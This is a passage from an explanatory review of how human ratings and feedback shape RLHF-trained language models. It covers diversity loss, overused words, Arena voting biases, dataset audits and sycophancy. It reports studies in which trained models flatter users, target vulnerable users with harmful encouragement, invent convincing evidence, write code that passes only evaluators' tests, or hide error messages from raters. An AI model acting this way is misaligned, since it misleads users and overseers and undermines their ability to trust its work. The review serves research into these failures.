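The mathematics shows why such a taste would reduce variety. Suppose the reward is an answer's true value plus a bonus for typicality, α · log π_start(y|x), where α is the strength of the taste. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

new probability ∝ π_start(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β)

If raters have no preference for typical answers, α is 0 and equally good answers keep their original proportions. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2. A joke that the starting model produced twice as often as an equally good one becomes four times as common, and one it produced ten times as often becomes a hundred times as common. Halving β raises the exponent to 3. These values of α are illustrative. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, but they used likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer,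 so their estimates can't be used in it directly.

Much of the lost variety seems recoverable. When the researchers asked models for five answers with a probability for each, variety in creative writing rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. A developer who wants raters to compare different jokes could generate them the same way.

Raters are only one possible cause of sameness, and in some models a minor one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers release a copy after every stage. The Think version was first trained on examples of reasoning by two other models. The Instruct version started from the model produced by that first stage and was then trained on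 examples from a wider range of sources. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the foundation model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

In both versions, most of the loss of variety came from imitating examples, before any training on preferences. Even the 23% loss in Instruct doesn't measure human taste alone, because GPT models judged some of the pairs in the preference data. Some loss of variety is also welcome, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. In creative writing, both versions lost 63% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the foundation model's more than 97% of the time.

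*The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar pattern in one-word answers from a larger Olmo model. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among 105 other models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. Stock characters can also come from training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced one open model's recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In other model families, preference training causes the largest drop in variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models' output varies more than the text it is meant to match, so sameness isn't inevitable. A developer should measure variety just before and just after training on raters' judgements before blaming the raters for sameness.

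### "Delve" and other favourite words

Around 2023, scientists noticed that words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" were suddenly common in research abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused. These words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts, so the model had probably not just copied their frequency from its original training text. A popular theory was that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on words common in their own English. Juzek and Ward checked samples of several varieties of English and found no evidence for this.

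They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The results were inconclusive, though participants disliked abstracts that began with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They used two versions of a small Llama model, one from before training on instructions and preferences and one from after, to continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" rose from 4 uses per million words before the training to 125 after it, and "nuanced" rose from fewer than 1 to 51. The researchers then had the trained model write many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length. In each pair, one version had many of the words that training had made more common and the other had few. They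 recruited 400 people in Africa and Asia, where AI companies often find raters, to choose between the two versions.

Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Even such a weak preference could matter, because it corresponds to a score gap of 0.10, and with β at 0.1 the ideal policy would write in the style with more of these words 72% of the time. The researchers argue that developers may have overlooked the preference because it is so weak.

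But the evidence for this small preference is weak. It was statistically significant in a test that treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant had supplied many of them. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between texts. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 49% to 56%, so there may be no preference at all. The experiment also did not directly test "delve", because the researchers had removed every abstract containing it or another of the best-known AI words. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, even though use of the word had grown the most.

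Nearly half the possible ratings were missing or unusable, mostly because participants had failed attention checks. Hurried raters might rely on impressive words more than the careful participants who remained, so the exclusions could hide part of the effect. The link between ratings and the words models overuse is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence for whole phrases is even weaker. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes chatbots' overuse of the "not X but Y" construction to RLHF, but it extrapolates from research on single words and does not compare models before and after training.

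### Votes on Arena

Unlike hired raters, visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, have no instructions for judging answers. They enter any prompt they like, see answers from two models, and vote for one or call a tie. The votes produce a widely followed ranking of models, and developers also use published votes as training data. Voters' tastes can therefore influence models directly, through training, and indirectly, because companies want to rank well.

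Movva and colleagues found strong preferences in the Arena data, even after excluding questions with objectively correct answers and correcting for length. Answers with headings, lists and bold text were 19 percentage points more likely to win. Refusals were 31 points less likely to win, and many of them were responses to toxic requests that the other model had answered. Voters also liked jokes and an informal tone, which participants in PRISM disliked.

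Arena's operators offer a correction for style. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + w · d)))

Here s is a model's strength, d is the difference between the two answers in some feature of style, such as length or the number of headings, and w is the weight that best fits the votes. If heavy formatting is worth 0.4, a model that always uses it would beat an equally strong model that writes plainly 60% of the time. The corrected ranking uses only s, so it would rank the two equally.

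The correction can't fully separate style from substance using votes alone. If better models also tend to write longer answers, some of their real advantage may be counted in w. Correcting the ranking also leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on them can still learn to favour headings. Nor does a term for style correct for voters' other tastes. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes that had punished refusals of harmful requests, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Arena's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time.

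Length can distort automatic rankings more than it distorts rankings based on public votes. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, correcting for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, raised its correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had favored long answers more than Arena's voters did.

### Auditing a dataset

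A developer can look for these tastes in a dataset before training on it. The quickest check is to count how often the longer answer wins. If it wins 60% of the time, the score gap is 0.41, and with β at 0.1 the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 58. Longer answers may deserve to win, so the next step is to repeat the count on pairs that raters or experts have scored as equally correct. To study another trait, such as formatting, the developer should compare answers of similar length or include the difference in length in a regression. Reporting the results with and without this correction helps because the correction can also remove credit for useful detail.

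Matching can't account for every difference between two answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice alone is consistent with a preference for small classes or for names that come earlier in the alphabet, though people assume the first. A **counterfactual edit** avoids some of this ambiguity by changing one trait and keeping the rest. A developer might add headings to an answer without altering a word, or replace "may" with "will", and ask raters or the reward model to choose between the two versions.

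Stiennon and colleagues used such edits to test whether reward models respond to substance as well as style. They swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, so that the person who had done something became the one it was done to. The larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time, so it was responding to more than length. Some traits are hard to edit without changing others. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer in a different tone, the models also changed how much they claimed and how often they refused.

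Edits test only the traits that a developer thinks of. The method that Movva and colleagues developed searches for others:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
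3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, correcting for length.

These features captured about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict beyond chance. They also matched 60% of the reasons that raters had written for their choices, compared with 33% for features picked at random. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) had used a language model to summarise preference data as written principles. When Movva and colleagues tried that method, it found fewer significant preferences and missed Arena users' tendency to vote against refusals.

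The first three steps need no ratings, so a developer can use them before paying for any to check that the candidate answers differ in the traits that raters are meant to judge. The results can also reveal reasons not to mix datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer win on Reddit and Arena but hurt its chances in Anthropic's data, so a reward model trained on all three would be learning from conflicting preferences.

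The features describe correlations, so someone still has to read the examples to interpret them. In Community Alignment, the multilingual dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment was an unlikely explanation. The examples suggested that models had brought up sustainability unprompted. A reward model trained on these ratings might still learn to score answers lower for discussing sustainability, even when it is relevant.

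Some apparent faults are also matters of taste. In the same dataset, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 percentage points less likely to win, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. A developer could let users choose the format instead of trying to correct for the majority's preference.

Where a preference is plainly harmful, correcting a small number of votes can be enough. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena votes that had most clearly favoured unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety tests, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on the corrected votes picked it 46.2% of the time and did no worse on other tests. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

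A model trained on a repaired dataset can still have a new fault, as happened with the length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a developer has removed a bias or moved it to another trait, because the difference appears only in what the trained model writes. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to tell the difference. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, accuracy and agreement with users in the results.

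## Sycophancy: when approval is the reward

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Some users would rather be told they are right than learn that they are wrong. A developer can count the words or headings in an answer, but to detect sycophancy they need to know what the user believes and whether it is true.

### What people and reward models preferred

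Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found four sycophantic habits:

- They praised an argument, poem or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They often backed down from correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
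- They shifted their answers towards a guess that the user had offered. A wrong guess lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.
- They repeated users' mistakes. If a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, a chatbot might analyse it as Plath's, even though it could name the real author when asked.

To see whether ratings could have taught these habits, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred a reply, all else equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

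Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and compared convincing replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller replies, since the bare corrections gave no details. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their task was demanding because they had no internet access and the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 agreeable replies.

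A later audit found a weaker and less uniform preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They had a language model grade how strongly each reply endorsed the user's claim and judge whether the claim was valid. The last column gives the gap between "more" and "less" for cases where the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships.

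| Dataset | Chosen reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (public visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not generally prefer flattery. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But a reward model could learn from those cases that agreement is good in itself, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency, as it can with length. The researchers did not train models on the data to test this.

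### How training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which training makes a model agree more. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and set A to 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. They start from the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight of exp(r/β). (Their paper defines β the other way up, as the pressure to raise the reward. Here it is still the strength of the KL penalty.) The effect of training is then

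change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Z is the average weight of the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. Since A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

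When β is high, training changes the model only slightly, and the weights rise almost in proportion to the scores. It is then enough to compare average scores, which is simpler. Agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

If the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices, the reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs. Counting how many pairs each kind of answer wins can mislead, because a few overwhelming wins for corrections can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement in that average.

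Suppose a user claims that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and the starting model corrects the user 80% of the time, agrees without praise 18%, and agrees while warmly praising the user's knowledge 2%. Suppose also that raters dislike agreement without praise but somewhat like the praise.

| Answer | Raters prefer it to a correction | Score | Share before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.1 with penalty |
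|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | – | 0 | 80% | 82.8% | 21.2% | 80% |
| Flat agreement | 43% | −0.3 | 18% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Agreement with praise | 62% | 0.5 | 2% | 3.4% | 78.6% | 19.9% |

The average score of the agreeing answers is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22, so corrections score higher on average. With β at 1, agreement falls from 20% to 17%. With β at 0.1, the weight of the flattering answer grows to 148, and m₁ is 14.9 while m₀ is 1. Agreement then rises to 79%, although a developer who checked only average scores would have expected it to fall.

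To prevent such increases, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example, setting λ to 0.27 brings agreement back to 20%. The researchers prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is closest to the one ordinary RLHF produces. But the penalty controls only how often the model agrees, and nearly all the remaining agreement in the example is flattery.

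The penalty also requires software that can reliably detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model may learn to exploit the software's errors during training. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a similar penalty when choosing the best of several answers, and sycophancy fell.

They tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. For each factual question in a set where the user was mistaken, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then generated new answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased agreement on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. This supports the claim that reward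 affects behaviour, but the claim that raters' bias affects reward remains theoretical because the experiment did not measure any rater's bias.

### Raters and users

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. An independent rater may not share the writer's misconception and has less reason to defend it. Anthropic's raters judged replies in their own conversations, but as paid workers they had little at stake, unlike chatbot users, who judge replies about their own beliefs, work and relationships.

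Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people judge advice about personal conflicts. They had 804 people read about someone else's dispute and answer from that person's perspective, and 800 others discuss a conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. Those who discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

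The quality ratings rose by the same percentage whether the conflict was real or imagined, which is weak evidence against the conjecture. But the experiments differed in other ways, and neither tested factual misconceptions.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how readily to agree. On benchmark questions where a mistaken user persisted, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the most sycophantic 9%. About 400 people then used these versions, and a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. The default may already have been agreeable enough to earn most of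 the approval it could get.

Companies can collect users' reactions cheaply and in huge numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on users' heart reactions to its chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the resulting models with the public, using at least a million prompts for each.

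A small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The models became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model with the larger weight also learned to say goodbye too early. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

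Han and colleagues found that the heart reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, though they did not measure sycophancy. A developer that trains on such reactions therefore needs another reward to protect accuracy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged harmful plans, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while it treated everyone else appropriately. The model often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests. Adding safety data to the training helped little. Using another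 model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were easier to tell apart than real people would be, so the experiment shows only that such targeting is possible.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

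The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. The company reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

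Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

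The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, on which a model trained to win approval was likely to do well. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 evaluation had the same weakness, because the raters who liked copied summaries also judged the final results.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

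OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as sycophancy or deception, even when metrics were good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight in release decisions. It also began adding sycophancy tests and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It did not announce that it would stop training on thumbs data, which it still described as often useful. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

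### Causes other than ratings

Human approval can't explain all sycophancy, because Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then made some forms worse, including biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes. But when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

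Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from before and after each available training stage. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured how confident a model was in its answer and how much a user's claim influenced it. The two measurements separate low confidence from strong influence as causes of a changed answer, since a confident model may keep its answer even if the claim influences it as much as it influences an unsure model.

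They found that giving weight to a user's claim and giving way to a user's objection had different origins. Every foundation model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", foundation models mostly kept their correct answers, while every model with further training dropped them more often. On the questions they had been least confident about, the released models usually dropped more than half of their correct answers.

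This second behaviour appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons. In the Tülu 3 models, it was strongest at that stage, and direct preference optimisation reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Example answers can therefore teach a model to give way, and preference data can reduce or worsen the problem.

Yao and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed partly because some measured whether models agreed with a claim in the prompt, while others measured whether they gave in to an objection. In a further check on models of up to 72 billion parameters, claims in the prompt still had an effect. But all the models answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

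Sycophancy also depends on a chatbot's personality and the information it has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models themselves, adding a short profile of the user just before a message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such information, not how often real users encounter the problem.

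Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the incentive either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for desirable qualities, its criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that challenged the user. The researchers chose 20 such qualities that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and trained a small Llama model on criteria that either promoted or suppressed each one. Training that promoted the qualities produced inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for training that suppressed them.

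### Measurements and remedies in 2026

Recent models still give in to pressure in long conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages each. In one scenario, the user wants to manipulate test data because a performance review is approaching. An AI judge checked whether each model gave in or flattered the user, and separately whether it ignored or distorted the feelings the user had described.

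With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of conversations. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it also failed most often to respond properly to users' feelings, in 26% of the conversations designed to test this. Nearly all the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed it.

The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first and another that also asked for proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

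| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The prompt that asked for both reduced sycophancy by about half or more in all four models that received it, without making them colder. But the researchers tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also favoured scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. This may make that model look worse relative to the others, and it means the rates don't show how common sycophancy is in everyday use.

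There is less evidence for remedies during training. Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthfulness to the conversations it scored. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting, but have tested neither idea. Filtering the data may not be enough. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic, and conclude that nobody has yet established a training method that fixes the problem.

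## When raters cannot tell which answer is right

A rater who wants accurate answers will still reward a wrong answer that looks right. This differs from carelessness because a careful rater can make the same error every time, and from rewarding sycophancy because it can happen to a rater who has no stake in the subject. Training on these ratings then makes answers look better to raters, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

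### Early examples

One of the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments had to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This was an easy case because the researchers could see the trick and knew what information the raters lacked.

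Bai and colleagues told Anthropic's raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest replies, but the raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The raters could have discovered this by clicking the links, though the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", Anthropic's trained model gave a plausible history with small errors that most readers would miss without a reference book. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback no longer penalises errors properly once they become subtle enough.

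Anthropic's reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The other reply was a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model scored the second reply much higher. But Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, and the reward model had trained only on text from models, so the unfamiliar style may have contributed to the higher score.

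### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage averaging 5,000 tokens, chose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

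The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the evaluators, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot.

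Wen and colleagues had people make the final judgments. For the reading task, they hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them 3 minutes per question with the passage on screen. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

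| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

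The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, such as economic statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

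Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the original reward. This suggests that most of the problem came from flaws in the original reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### What the experiment can support

The reading task had a three-minute limit, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument thoroughly. The evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of questions even before training. Wen and colleagues compared their time limits with the minute or so that anonymous visitors may spend on a public voting site, but they did not test whether more time would have helped.

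Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on the work, made a more serious criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages, and that the model in training received only the first 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened training passages, and it judged that 88.6% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main thing training could improve was how convincing the argument sounded.

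Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to just over 70%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text.

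They repeated only the version that used Arena votes and did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would still accept the repaired model's wrong answers. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also lost their endings and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain those models.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people without time to read long sources, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. Their paper had not mentioned withholding the passages or shortening the inputs, and it had described the setup as standard.

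The percentages in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence about the narrower case where both the reward model and the model in training lack what they need to find the truth. A developer can create similar conditions by asking raters to judge claims without sources. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment supports that claim.

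### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in theory when raters see only part of what a model did. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that the rater reads. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

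Suppose, using invented values, that skipping the installation is worth 0 to the rater, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A trusting rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, and so values it at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this rater will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 98% of the time, even though the hidden failure is worse. A suspicious rater who puts the chance at 90% values the silent log at −5.4 and will prefer the hidden failure only 40% of the time.

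The trusting rater has clear values and applies them consistently. A million more comparisons would not help, because they would only measure the 98% more precisely and teach the reward model to predict accurately how good the work looks. Combining votes from several such raters would not help either, because they all read the same log.

Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that is ideal by this reward but not by the rater's true values must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the policy's work more than they would overestimate the best policy's. In overjustification, the policy sacrifices real value so that raters underestimate its work less. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends an hour's meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that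 the same events always look the same to the rater. The problem also affects direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same choices.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the reward model in four small simulations, and training found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Raters' choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Many pairs of values give the same average, so more ratings of the same kind can't show which pair is right.

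The developer needs ratings based on different information. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap ratings of the log with some expensive ones in which raters see everything, or letting raters question the model about what it did. Questioning the model depends on getting honest answers from it, which is still an unsolved problem.

### Time, expertise and written critiques

Ample time and relevant experience do not always enable raters to tell which answer is right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

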